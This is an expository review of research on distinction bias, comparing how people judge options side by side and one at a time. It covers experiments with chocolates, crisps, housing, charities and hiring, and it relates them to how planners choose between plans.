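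The same thing could have happened with the poems. A student who reads about 80 buyers may think of other modest successes, while one who reads about 240 may think of books that sold in the thousands. Both might circle 7 or 8 to mean they would be happy with a result of that sort, even if the second would feel considerably happier. Someone who has just read 25 negative words may similarly judge the experience against other unpleasant tasks of that length. The ratings would then be similar even though the feelings differed, and the joint forecasters, who applied one standard to all the options, might have been right.

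This objection casts doubt on the results that distinction bias most depends on, the tiny gaps in separate evaluation between 80, 160 and 240 buyers and between short and long lists of words. It matters less for the findings about differences in kind. Students who saw one scenario rated 80 buyers almost five points above none, so any shift in their standards was too small to hide that difference. If their standards did shift, the true gap may be even larger, in which case joint evaluation shrank it by more than the ratings indicate.

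Birnbaum's own demonstration has turned out to have a simpler explanation. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated it with 444 people on Mechanical Turk. On the original scale, 9 again received a higher average rating than 221 (6.10 against 4.51). When other participants answered on an unnumbered slider, 221 was rated higher (3.79 against 2.61, after conversion to the same scale). On the original scale, more than half of those who rated the number 9 gave it a 9. They had apparently confused the response scale with the range of numbers they were supposed to have in mind. In a second experiment with a scale from 1 to 1,000, the average ratings were about 29 for the number 9 and 218 for 221.

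That confusion is unlikely to have affected the poem experiment, because participants could not copy "80 buyers" onto a happiness scale that ends at 9. But Birnbaum's general warning still applied in a third experiment, in which Leong and colleagues used only the slider. Participants rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros prompt a comparison with three-digit numbers. The minus sign brings negative numbers to mind, and 2 seems small to people thinking only of positive ones.

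The same problem can affect judgments of value. Leong and colleagues cite research in which people rated a gamble as more attractive when it included a small possible loss, probably because the loss changed what they compared the gamble with. They also cite A. Peter McGraw and colleagues on loss aversion. When separate groups rate gains and losses, losses may seem to have no more impact than gains of the same size. McGraw and colleagues attribute this to people judging losses only against other losses, which hides the greater impact of losses. A critic of Hsee and Zhang would make a very similar argument about the flat ratings for book sales.

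Reasoning alone cannot settle whether the criticism applies to their experiments. Many psychologists found it plausible that 9 and 221 bring very different comparisons to mind, and Leong and colleagues found that any such difference was too weak to reverse the ratings. The poem data offer slight evidence against one version of the criticism, in which people compare each figure with others that have the same number of digits. That shift in standards should have affected the step from 80 to 160 but not the step from 160 to 240, yet the separate ratings hardly rose at either step. People may still have shifted their standards in some other way.

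In Hsee and Zhang's follow-up with course grades, the joint and separate curves almost coincided. This shows that people who see only one outcome can use the full happiness scale, but it doesn't answer the objection. A student who sees a C already knows about the other grades, so all the students share the same standard of comparison. Both the objection and the theory imply that the curves should coincide in this case, so the result doesn't favor one over the other.

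A better reply is that shifting standards may change the feelings themselves. Some psychologists have defended experiments with separate groups because people in real life usually meet one situation without its alternatives. If a student with 80 buyers thinks of other modest successes and so feels proud, the pride is real. On this view, the flat ratings are correct. Hsee and Zhang already allow for such comparisons in separate evaluation. The disagreement is about whether this private comparison changes people's feelings or only the numbers they choose to describe them.

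Whether equal ratings reflect equal feelings probably depends on the kind of feeling. Two patients may both call their pain moderate, one thinking of headaches and the other of major surgery, so it would be rash to conclude that they hurt equally. Pride in sales depends much more on comparison than pain does. Equal ratings are therefore better evidence of equal feelings when residents judge their incomes than when they judge how cold their homes are. Researchers could check this by asking people what they were comparing their situation with, or by looking at evidence other than ratings, such as how well people sleep in colder homes or whether they pay to heat them.

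Joint evaluation complicates measurement because the set of options also gives people information. A student who sees the figures 0, 80, 160 and 240 may infer that a book of poems can sell 240 copies on campus, which makes 80 look like a failure. Leong and colleagues point out that such inferences can produce apparent reversals between joint and separate evaluation even though nobody's preferences have changed. Students who see all four figures may correctly predict how it feels to have 80 buyers when you know that 240 was possible, while those who see only one figure are predicting the feelings of someone who doesn't know this. Researchers could test this by telling people who see one scenario what range of sales is usual. If their ratings then differ more between scenarios, information explains at least part of the difference between joint and separate evaluation.

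A reviewer who learned such information from rejected plans would still be wrong about residents who never learn it, but may be right about those who do.

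## Choices and forecasts checked against experience

To show that comparison leads people to choose badly, researchers must measure both what people choose when they see all the options and how each option feels to someone who has only that one. Hsee and Zhang measured both in an experiment with 243 students at a large university on the east coast of China. They offered two combinations of a task and a reward. In the first, a student recalled a personal failure and wrote a short account of it while eating a 15-gram Dove chocolate. In the second, the student wrote about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Students could not save the chocolate for later.

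One combination paired recalling a failure with a large chocolate, and the other paired recalling a success with a small one. Recalling a failure differs in kind from recalling a success, while the chocolates differ only in degree, so the theory predicts that people who compare the combinations will give the chocolate too much weight. One group of students compared them, chose one and then carried it out. A second group chose for other students. The remaining students were each given one combination and did not know that the other existed.

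In each of the two choosing groups, 65% took the failure with the large chocolate. The students without a choice rated their overall experience from −4 (extremely unhappy) to 4 (extremely happy). Their average was 2.41 for the success and −0.71 for the failure, so most choosers picked the combination that these students rated about three points lower.

### Choosing for people who will never see the alternative

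The students who chose for others were in much the same position as a reviewer. Hsee and Zhang asked them to pick whatever would make the other students happiest, and told them that those students would not know about the option they rejected. These instructions ruled out a possibility left open by the experiments with poems and word lists, that forecasters were predicting the feelings of someone who knew all the alternatives.

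After choosing, the students predicted how the others would feel about each task and each chocolate. The table compares their average predictions with the ratings of the students who had no choice.

| | Predicted for others | Felt by students with one option |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Recalling a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| **Difference between the tasks** | **2.71** | **4.52** |
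| Eating the 15 g chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |
| Eating the 5 g chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |
| **Difference between the chocolates** | **2.20** | **−0.29** |

The choosers expected the large chocolate to bring 2.20 points more happiness than the small one. It brought no more, and the slight difference in favour of the small one could be due to chance. Their biggest mistake about the chocolates was to expect people to be almost indifferent to the small one, probably because the choosers had just seen a chocolate three times its size. People who had seen only the small chocolate liked it fairly well.

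The choosers also underestimated how much the task would matter, mainly because they did not foresee how unpleasant writing about a failure would be. The theory allows for this error, but the error also pushed them towards the wrong option. They misjudged the difference between the chocolates by about 2.5 points and the difference between the tasks by about 1.8.

These forecasts don't fully explain the choices. Adding up the choosers' average predictions would have favored the success by 2.60 points to 2.09, and by 3.19 to 1.35 among students who chose for themselves. Even side by side, the large chocolate's predicted lead was no bigger than the success's, so the condition for a mischoice was not met, yet about two thirds of each group chose the failure. The averages may hide a minority who expected the failure to be dreadful, while most students thought it would hardly matter. People may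 also not judge a combination by adding up its parts.

Another possibility is that the choosers did not follow their own forecasts. Hsee and colleagues had already described such a tendency, which they called lay rationalism. When choosing, people give extra weight to things that seem rational to care about, such as quantity and price. When asked to choose between a small heart-shaped chocolate and a large cockroach-shaped one, most people chose the cockroach, but most also said they would enjoy the heart more.

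To check for this, Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 students to predict which combination would make other people happier, without choosing one. Of these, 66% named the failure with the large chocolate, almost exactly the share who had chosen it. This suggests that the choosers were trying to maximise happiness but got it wrong. However, a majority of that size among 33 people could be due to chance. The check also doesn't explain why people's predictions for the whole combination differed from the sum of their predictions for its parts.

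### Other explanations for the chocolate results

The choosers had not yet written about a failure, whereas the students who rated the experience had. To test whether this inexperience caused the choosers' error, Hsee and Zhang asked the students without a choice to predict their overall experience just before they began. These students were as inexperienced as the choosers but had only one option to think about. On average they predicted −0.65 for the failure and 2.52 for the success, almost the same as their later ratings of −0.71 and 2.41. Like the accuracy of the single-task forecasts about word lists, this is evidence against both inexperience and neglected adaptation as the cause. It is also the strongest evidence in the experiment that comparison caused the error.

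The students who chose for themselves provide weaker evidence. Those who chose the success ended up much happier than those who chose the failure (2.61 against 0.09), but they had sorted themselves into the two groups, so we don't know how the students who chose the failure would have felt with the other option. The more cheerful students may have preferred to write about a success, or may have had better successes to write about. The students who chose the failure did feel somewhat better than those who were given the same combination. Hsee and Zhang suggest that people may have justified the choice to themselves, but the self-sorting could also explain the difference.

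A more serious problem is that the large chocolate always came with the failure. Writing about a painful memory may have spoiled the chocolate, and a larger piece might well please someone in a neutral mood. The choosers rated the chocolates on their own and may have been right about them. Hsee and Zhang could have separated the two effects by adding a group that wrote about a failure with the small chocolate and another that wrote about a success with the large one. The rating-scale objection applies here too, since people may rate a 5-gram chocolate highly because they judge it as a small treat.

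Neither problem changes the finding that most choosers picked the less pleasant combination, but they make the reason less certain. Forgetting that misery spoils small pleasures is a different mistake from exaggerating those pleasures, and looking at the plans one at a time might not help a reviewer who forgets.

The published tests cover about 110 choosers and 65 students who were given no choice, which leaves nearly 70 of the 243 students unaccounted for. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

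Hsee and Zhang ran a similar experiment with pictures and noise. One option paired a picture of an ugly adult with a steady 72-decibel noise, and the other paired a picture of a cute baby with the same kind of noise at 78 decibels. The choosers compared samples of both before choosing. Whether they chose for themselves or for others, they preferred the ugly adult with the quieter noise. People who experienced only one option were happier with the baby and the louder noise, and so were people who had chosen for themselves.

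This experiment is useful because the result held with such different materials and with choosers who had sampled the options. People also feel noise directly, and the later theory of evaluability implies a smaller bias for such attributes. But the louder noise always came with the nicer picture, and the picture may have made the noise easier to bear. The 2004 paper gives no ratings or group sizes for this experiment, which came from a manuscript that was unpublished at the time. The direct evidence that distinction bias leads people to choose a worse experience comes from one research team.

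### When the alternative stays in view

People who live in a chosen future may know about the alternatives, especially if other towns or countries have adopted them. If they kept comparing their future with the alternatives, a reviewer who had compared the plans side by side would predict their feelings fairly well. Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, tested how much people compare when the alternative is right in front of them. They gave Harvard students potato crisps along with a food that most people like more, such as chocolate, or less, such as sardines.

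In the first experiment, some students ate the chocolate or the sardines, then ate the crisps and marked on a 143-millimetre line how much they had enjoyed them. Other students only imagined eating both foods and predicted their enjoyment. In the second experiment, the crisps came first so that the other food's aftertaste could not affect them. In the third, the researchers left a selection of better or worse foods in a corner of the room and never mentioned them. The worse selection included plain tofu, Spam and canned haggis.

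The table gives the average enjoyment of the crisps in millimetres.

| Other food | Students | Forecast, better food | Forecast, worse food | Eaten, better food | Eaten, worse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisps | 45 | 74.6 | 115.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| After the crisps | 31 | 48.8 | 101.8 | 102.3 | 114.0 |
| In the corner | 45 | 56.2 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |

In all three experiments, the forecasters expected to enjoy the crisps much more alongside a worse food than alongside a better one. The other food made no clear difference to how much students enjoyed the crisps when they ate them.

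Morewedge and colleagues attribute this to attention. Comparing two foods takes mental effort because a person has to keep both in mind and find a way in which they are alike before noticing how they differ. Eating takes up much of a person's attention, but imagining a meal leaves plenty for comparison. Forecasters therefore compare the foods, and fail to realise that they will have less attention to spare when they eat.

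If this is right, eaters should start comparing when the comparison is easy or the eating is undemanding. The fourth experiment, with 119 students, made the comparison easier for some of them by serving a better or worse brand of crisps first. The fifth, with 98 students, slowed the eating down for some of them. Students ate one crisp each time a bell rang, either every 15 seconds, which was about their natural pace, or every 45 seconds. The next table shows how much more students enjoyed the crisps, or expected to, when the other food was the worse one.

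| | Forecasters | Eaters |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate or sardines first | 26.8 | −2.1 |
| Better or worse crisps first | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| One crisp every 15 seconds | 37.2 | −11.3 |
| One crisp every 45 seconds | 25.9 | 32.3 |

Both results fit the explanation. The eaters compared one brand of crisps with another, and compared crisps with chocolate or sardines when they had time between bites. The forecasters anticipated neither change. Their forecasts were about right for the slow pace, but with the two brands they expected too small a difference. So people who forecast with an alternative in mind sometimes underestimate its effect.

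These experiments isolate the effect of an alternative better than the chocolate experiment does, because everyone judged the same amount of the same kind of crisps and the researchers assigned the other food at random. But they measure how much an alternative affects the enjoyment of one food, whereas distinction bias concerns how different two options will feel to people who each have one. The results mainly support an assumption behind the theory, that people's experience is often close to separate evaluation even when they could compare.

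The evidence is also thin. Each average in the five experiments comes from only about 8 to 15 students. In every experiment, the key test of whether forecasters and eaters responded differently had a p-value between 0.026 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. If all five effects were real and large enough for samples this small to detect reliably, some of the p-values should have been much lower. The true effects are therefore probably smaller than those reported in the tables, and the attention explanation depends on two tests that each had a p-value of 0.04.

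Morewedge and colleagues point out that eating may absorb more attention than having an income or a home, which matters for anything people live with for years. A resident probably won't think about other towns while cooking dinner, but has plenty of idle moments in which to do so, and a neighbour's slightly larger flat is as easy to compare with one's own as one brand of crisps is with another.

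### The housing lottery

In 2003 Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published a study of students whose university assigned them to dormitories at random. Wilson and Gilbert report that the students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be a year later in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy.

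The lottery assigned students to buildings, so cheerful students could not end up in the better ones by choosing them. This avoids the self-selection problem that arose when students chose their own chocolate. But because nobody chose a building, the study is about wrong forecasts and can't show a mischoice.

The students seem to have focused on the wrong things when they predicted their happiness. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2022) reports that they gave physical features far more weight than social ones, although the social ones turned out to matter more. The Harvard Crimson (2010) describes the same pattern among first-year students at Harvard, who are assigned their later accommodation on "Housing Day". When researchers asked what would matter most to their happiness, the students named social life, community and relationships with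 roommates, but immediately before Housing Day they put much more emphasis on the buildings. The newspaper quotes a research paper that faults them for focusing too much on "highly variable features of the houses".

The isolation effect is the tendency to ignore what options have in common when comparing them. This is a sensible shortcut when someone only needs to rank the options. If a student will have the same roommates in every building, they can't make one building better than another. But the shortcut misleads her when she predicts how happy each building would make her, because the shared features she ignored will still make up most of her life.

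Suppose, with invented numbers, that her happiness is a weighted average of her social life (80%) and her building (20%). Her social life is a 6 wherever she lives, and the two buildings are a 6 and a 2. Her happiness would be 6.0 in the better building and 5.2 in the worse one, a difference of 0.8. If she forgets about her social life and judges by the buildings alone, she predicts 6 and 2, a difference of 4, which is five times the real one. She has rated the buildings correctly but given them too much weight. Under distinction bias, she would instead weight the building correctly but exaggerate how different a 6 and a 2 would feel to live in.

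The housing lottery results can't be used to separate these two errors or to measure how much each contributed. All the forecasters knew that some buildings were better than others, and no group made predictions about one building without thinking of the rest. The students also had a year between forecast and outcome to get used to their rooms and make the best of them. Wilson and Gilbert present the study as an example of the impact bias in general, which is as much as the design supports.

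Overall happiness is also a broad measure. A student may dislike a dark room every day and still report being as happy as a friend in a sunny one, because friends and coursework matter more to both. The result shows that the buildings made little difference to students' lives as a whole, but students may have cared about their rooms more than it suggests. But students on the same campus can easily see how others live, so their almost equal happiness suggests that being able to compare did not make those in the worse buildings much less happy.

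### Differences that people go on feeling

Some differences of degree matter even to people who experience only one of the options, and a reviewer needs to know which. Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009), in *Wealth, Warmth, and Well-Being*, argue that whether happiness is relative or absolute depends on what people are happy about. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* describes interviews in which Hsee and his co-authors asked people in 31 Chinese cities how happy they were with the winter temperature of their homes and with their jewellery.

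Including many cities helps because people probably compare themselves mostly with others nearby. Suppose homes average 20°C in one city and 14°C in another. If people enjoyed warmth only when their own home was warmer than their neighbours', residents of the two cities would, on average, be equally happy with their temperatures. If warmth is pleasant in itself, people in the warmer city will be happier, even if they have never visited the other one.

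People were happier with warmer rooms both within cities and between them. Happiness with jewellery depended much more on context. Chicago Booth relates this to a distinction that Hsee draws with Yanping Tu between biologically hardwired preferences, such as for warmth, and learned ones, such as for luxury goods. Learned preferences may provide less lasting happiness.

The interviews show where a forecaster would be right to expect a lasting difference, but they can't show distinction bias, because nobody made a forecast. Two chilly homes may be on the same side of a person's reference point, but the colder one will still feel worse every evening. A reviewer who discounted every difference of degree would avoid a mistake about jewellery but make one about heating. Other things may also vary with temperature. Households with warm homes may have more money, for example, though this matters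 less when the question is about the temperature itself.

Yang and Hsee later tested a method for distinguishing things that affect happiness regardless of social context (type A) from those that affect it only through social context (type B). They checked the method against experiments, which are better in theory but less practical, and then applied it to influences on the happiness of students and people with work experience. They hope it can help policymakers decide where to invest. If living space were type B, a plan that gave every household ten extra square metres would make hardly anyone happier, even though it would look clearly better on paper.

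Income may be partly of this second type. Hsee and Zhang use their theory to explain why average happiness has not risen with wealth from one generation to the next. People seldom compare their income with what their parents' generation earned, so on this account most of the gain goes unnoticed. They cite the economist van Praag, who distinguishes between how people rate various fictitious incomes and how people with different incomes rate their own. Ratings generally rise more steeply with income in the first case, as the theory implies they should when people evaluate options jointly rather than separately. Hsee and Zhang offer their explanation as an addition to older ones, such as adaptation and rising aspirations, which could produce the same pattern.

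### Home buyers in Germany

Another of Hsee and Zhang's main examples is a man who lives in a 3,000-square-foot house within walking distance of work and could have 4,000 square feet for the same price, but with an hour's drive. They expect him to overestimate the value of the extra space. In support, they cite Frey and Stutzer's finding that people with longer commutes are less happy with their lives despite larger homes or higher incomes. That looks like the result of a mischoice, but the finding alone doesn't show what the commuters had expected.

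Odermatt and Stutzer used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey that represents the German population. Interviewers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and in many years also ask how satisfied they expect to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer identified 839 people who moved from a rented home to one they had bought and gave the purchase as their reason for moving. They compared each buyer's predictions with the same person's satisfaction about five years later.

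Some people are always optimistic, so a simple comparison of the two answers would be misleading. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore measured changes from each person's own earlier level, which they took from answers given at least four years before the move. Let *P(t)* be the change in predicted satisfaction at time *t* and *L(t + 5)* the change in actual satisfaction five years later. The prediction error is

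*E(t) = P(t) − L(t + 5)*.

They also controlled for age, region, survey year and circumstances such as employment, and compared buyers with people who kept renting to help separate the effects of buying from general trends.

| When the buyer made the prediction | Predicted rise | Actual rise about five years later | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 4 months before moving | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
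| In the first 4 months after moving | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 5 to 12 months after moving | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The buyers' satisfaction rose by 0.42 points in the first four months. They had expected the gain to last, but most of it faded. Their overestimate of 0.25 points is more than a third of the difference in life satisfaction between having a job and being unemployed. Many were probably still somewhat better off than before, though, so the overestimate doesn't show that they should have kept renting.

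These results show that people can overestimate the benefits of a major real-life decision, even when they have strong reasons to think carefully. They don't show that comparison caused the overestimate, because interviewers asked about life in general and never varied whether a buyer was thinking about one home or several. The timing also counts against comparison as the main cause. Someone who has lived in a new home for several months has stopped viewing houses and should be much closer to separate evaluation, but the overestimate was still 0.20 points. The buyer may still be comparing the new home with the old rented one, but a simpler explanation is that buyers did not expect to get used to owning a home.

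Two other findings suggest that beliefs about ownership matter. People who moved to another rented home also overestimated how satisfied they would be, but by considerably less, so excitement about a new place doesn't fully explain the buyers' error. Among the buyers, only those who placed a relatively high value on income, success, the ability to buy goods and the like made significant errors. Odermatt and Stutzer take this as a sign that some people have mistaken ideas about what will satisfy them. Such ideas could distort a forecast about a single house as easily as a comparison between two.

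There is better evidence that comparison affects what people spend on housing. Odermatt and Stutzer cite a 2006 study by Simonsohn and Loewenstein of households that moved from expensive cities to cheaper ones. These households spent more on housing in the new city, apparently because its prices seemed low next to those they were used to. Simonsohn and Loewenstein ruled out other explanations, such as poor information about the local market. Spending data can't show whether the movers enjoyed their more expensive homes enough to justify the cost.

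## When side-by-side comparison improves judgment

People can also misjudge an option when they see it on its own, because they may overlook something important without a comparison. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale in a shop where a set of dinnerware usually cost between $30 and $60. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set therefore had seven more usable pieces. The table shows the average price students were willing to pay.

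| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only one set offered about $9 more for the smaller one. They probably had little idea whether 31 intact pieces was a lot, but they could easily tell that a set with nine broken pieces was flawed. Students who saw both sets offered almost $9 more for the larger set and $3 less for the smaller one than students who saw only one.

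The students who saw both sets judged their value more accurately, since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away. When Vonasch and colleagues repeated the study, people who saw only one set again valued the smaller one more, but those who saw both showed little preference for the larger. Comparing the sets therefore seems to stop people from marking the larger one down for its broken pieces, without making them value the extra cups much.

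### Overhead costs and lives saved

Donors can make a mistake about charities similar to the one about crockery. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give to one or both of two charities. Participants could give up to $500 in total, whether they saw one charity or both.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
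| Administration, per $1,000 donated | $600 | $50 |
| Lives saved, per $1,000 donated | 5 | 2 |
| Average gift from people who saw one charity | $156 | $254 |
| Average gift from people who saw both | $310 | $102 |

Among people who saw only one charity, those shown Charity B, which had low overhead, gave more than those shown Charity A, which saved more lives. People who saw both gave three times as much to Charity A. The shared limit partly explains why gifts to Charity B fell, but not why gifts to Charity A doubled. Caviola and colleagues call the underlying error evaluability bias, which means weighting a criterion by how easy it is to assess instead of how important it is. Most people can tell that 60% is a lot to spend on administration, but few know how many lives a good charity saves for $1,000.

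In a second experiment, with 201 people, the number of lives saved had no clear effect on donations among people who saw only one charity. When overhead was 5%, they gave an average of $284 if told the charity saved five lives and $316 if told it saved two, a difference that could be due to chance. Overhead had a large effect, with the average gift to a charity that saved five lives falling from $284 at 5% overhead to $192 at 30% and $117 at 90%.

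Other participants compared one of the five-life charities with the two-life charity. They gave more to the five-life charity in every pairing, by $298 when its overhead was 5% and by $80 when it was 90%, though the $80 difference could be due to chance. Comparison reduced the influence of overhead but did not remove it. Donors may dislike overhead for its own sake or, as Caviola and colleagues note, treat it as a sign of waste or corruption.

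Comparison also did not lead people to save as many lives as they could. In the first experiment, the average gifts of people who saw both charities would have saved about 1.75 lives. The same money would have saved about 2.06 lives if they had given it all to Charity A.

The result also depends on the charitable cause. When 84 people considered charities that cut carbon dioxide emissions, those who saw only one charity gave clearly more if it had low overhead, while those who saw both showed no clear preference. In *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022), a replication with both human and animal charities, people again relied on cost-effectiveness when they compared. Caviola and colleagues concede that their experiments don't prove that anyone misstated their values, since a donor might sincerely prefer low overhead. But someone who wants to save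 lives would do better to compare the charities.

### Hiring and gender

Comparison can also weaken the influence of something that shouldn't count. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015) found that people who compared candidates relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes than people who saw one candidate at a time.

The candidates were students who had done two rounds of either a maths task (adding up two-digit numbers) or a verbal task (finding words in a grid of letters). Another 554 participants acted as employers. They learned each candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could hire a candidate or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer that person gave in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others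 saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10.

First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not. Even so, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 in maths hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 57% hired the woman, 3% hired the man and the rest took someone at random. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers hired the candidate with the below-average score in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation. Some fall was expected because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, but random choice would have reduced the share only from 50% to 33%.

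In a control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told 110 employers a single candidate's second-round score, which determined the employers' pay. Gender then made almost no difference to their hiring decisions. This suggests that the employers in the main experiment had mistaken beliefs about how men and women would perform, rather than simply preferring to hire one or the other.

Comparison may have helped by making employers think more carefully. It also gave them more information, since a woman who outscores a man is evidence against the stereotype. Bohnet and colleagues show how this could work with a simple model. Suppose an employer believes that men score *h* points above the average in maths and women *h* points below it. Let *τ²* be the variance of that belief, which is larger the less sure the employer is, and *σ²* the variance of individual scores. After seeing only a woman who scored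 10, the employer revises *h* to

*hσ² / (σ² + τ²)*.

This is smaller than before but still positive, so the employer still expects women to do worse than average. After seeing her together with a man who scored 9, the employer revises *h* to

*(hσ² − τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²)*,

which is negative if *τ²* is greater than *hσ²*. The employer now expects women to do better than men, and hires her. But individual maths scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the employer began by believing that men score half a point above average, the standard deviation of that belief would have to be more than 2 points for one pair of candidates to reverse it. Few people hold a stereotype so loosely, so extra information probably explains only part of the result.

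Some of the improvement may have come from distinction bias. One point is a small gap when scores vary so much, but it may have looked more important than it was when employers compared candidates side by side. Any exaggeration did no harm, because the only competing factor was gender, which deserved no weight. The scores in each pair always differed, so the experiment didn't test whether employers would have used gender to choose between candidates with the same score.

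### Criteria that people are willing to defend

The employers knew that the average score was 10, so they could tell that 9 was below average without seeing a second candidate. The difficulty of judging a score on its own therefore can't fully explain why so many of them hired a candidate who had scored 9. In *Beyond preference reversal*, Li and Hsee (2019) add a second property, justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on an attribute.

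Earlier studies, such as the one with the two programmers, mostly used options that differed in two attributes. When preferences reversed, researchers couldn't tell whether comparison had strengthened one attribute, weakened the other, or both. Li and Hsee used options that differed in only one. They propose that an attribute has more effect in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation if it is justifiable but hard to judge alone, such as whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs. It has less effect if it is easy to judge alone but hard to justify, such as whether the programmer belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination. Their four experiments supported both claims, especially the second, which nobody had tested before. One experiment varied evaluability and justifiability independently, and another took place in a naturally occurring setting.

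This fits the hiring results. An employer who sees only one man can hire him without noticing that his gender played a part. To choose him over a woman with a better score, the employer would need a reason, and the obvious one, that he is a man, is embarrassing. The need for a reason may also explain why overhead still had some influence on donors who compared charities, since many people think a charity should keep its overhead low.

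But people can be wrong about what should count. According to Lu and Hsee, a good-looking candidate with less experience does better when seen alone, while a plain-looking candidate with more experience does better in a comparison. For most jobs, comparison therefore improves the choice. But a buyer who believes that loudspeakers should be chosen for their sound will discount an ugly design in the same way, and may regret it. Similarly, a reviewer who has to defend a choice of plan in writing may find it easier to cite extra floor space than a pleasant street, even if residents would enjoy the street more. Comparison can suppress legitimate feelings that are hard to defend as well as prejudices.

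### The dispute over which mode to trust

A reversal between joint and separate evaluation alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong. Hsee and Zhang call such a reversal an internal inconsistency, meaning that people's preferences change when they shouldn't. Identifying a substantive inconsistency, a failure to choose what is best for oneself, requires an outside standard.

Hsee had already proposed two such standards in 1998. Joint evaluation is usually better for finding the option with the higher objective quality, and separate evaluation is often better for predicting how much people will enjoy an option. In one of the "less is better" studies, students who each saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for 7 ounces in an overfilled small cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in an underfilled large one. The larger serving is objectively better, but someone eating the smaller one isn't comparing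 the two and may well enjoy it more. Hsee also imagines a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. Even a critic who shares the readers' tastes may pick the version they would like less, because each reader will see only one.

Hsee and Zhang therefore advise matching the mode of choice to the mode of experience. A shopper choosing something to use on its own should avoid direct comparison. But a woman buying a dress for a party where guests will compare each other's clothes should compare dresses in the shop. Hsee and Zhang also recommend comparison when the aim is something other than experience and comparison is more likely to achieve it, as when a college admissions officer wants the applicants with the greatest academic potential.

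The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical of both modes. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) argues that people may ignore an important attribute in separate evaluation because they can't judge it, and may overweight an unimportant one in joint evaluation because the contrast is so clear. The right mode therefore depends on the goal, such as improving consumers' welfare, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. Sunstein thinks "global evaluation" would sometimes be much better than either mode, but is often not feasible.

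In one of Sunstein's examples, described in Conversable Economist's post of the same title (2018), two candidates are running for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but was convicted of a minor crime, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People who see only one candidate rate the law-abiding one higher, while those who see both prefer the one who would create more jobs. Neither answer is obviously a mistake. Voters who see one candidate may not know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot, and the larger number may distract voters who see both from the candidate's character.

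Side-by-side comparison may not improve judgment even in some cases where many readers would say it does. People who see two used dictionaries together will pay more for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for a like-new one with 10,000 entries, but people who see only one of them will pay more if it is the newer-looking one. Marginal Revolution's commentary, also titled *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), points out that the bigger dictionary might be worse on most occasions because it is heavier to carry and takes longer to search. The commentary still favors having all the information and trying to work out what matters, but admits that this preference may itself be a bias.

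Sunstein also warns that sellers can exploit either separate or joint evaluation. If buyers will see one product, the seller can emphasise a good feature that is easy to judge and describe a poor one with a figure they can't interpret. If buyers will compare products, the seller can emphasise a feature that sounds important and on which the product is clearly better, whether or not the difference will affect anyone's life. An AI system or planning office has the same opportunity when it chooses which plans to show together and which figures to print beside them.

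Both sides accept that the right mode depends on the goal, but they differ over how far to trust separate evaluation when the goal is a good experience. Hsee and Zhang's advice works best when people considering one option can imagine roughly how its future user will experience it, as they could with the word lists and chocolates. A written description may not make that possible. A reviewer who reads that bedrooms will have 48 decibels of traffic noise at night may not know whether that is loud and so ignore it, but residents will hear it every night. Seeing a second plan with 40 decibels would at least draw the reviewer's attention to the noise, though the reviewer still wouldn't know how much the difference would bother anyone.

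### Fairness as a quality and as a feeling

Some goals can't be achieved without comparison. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001), the goal is a legal system that treats similar cases alike. People judging one case of business fraud mostly compare it with other frauds, so they may be outraged by one that is unusually bad for a fraud and forget that people regard other kinds of harm as much worse. When they have to compare different kinds of cases, they often change their minds about how severe the punishments should be.

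Legal institutions make it harder to compare cases. Lawyers aren't allowed to tell American juries what other juries have awarded, and each regulatory agency sets penalties only for its own field. The resulting penalties may seem sensible within each field but arbitrary when compared across fields. Sunstein and colleagues suggest "coherence commissions" to find and correct the worst anomalies. No one can tell from a single case whether the law treats it like similar ones, so comparison doesn't distort judgment for this purpose.

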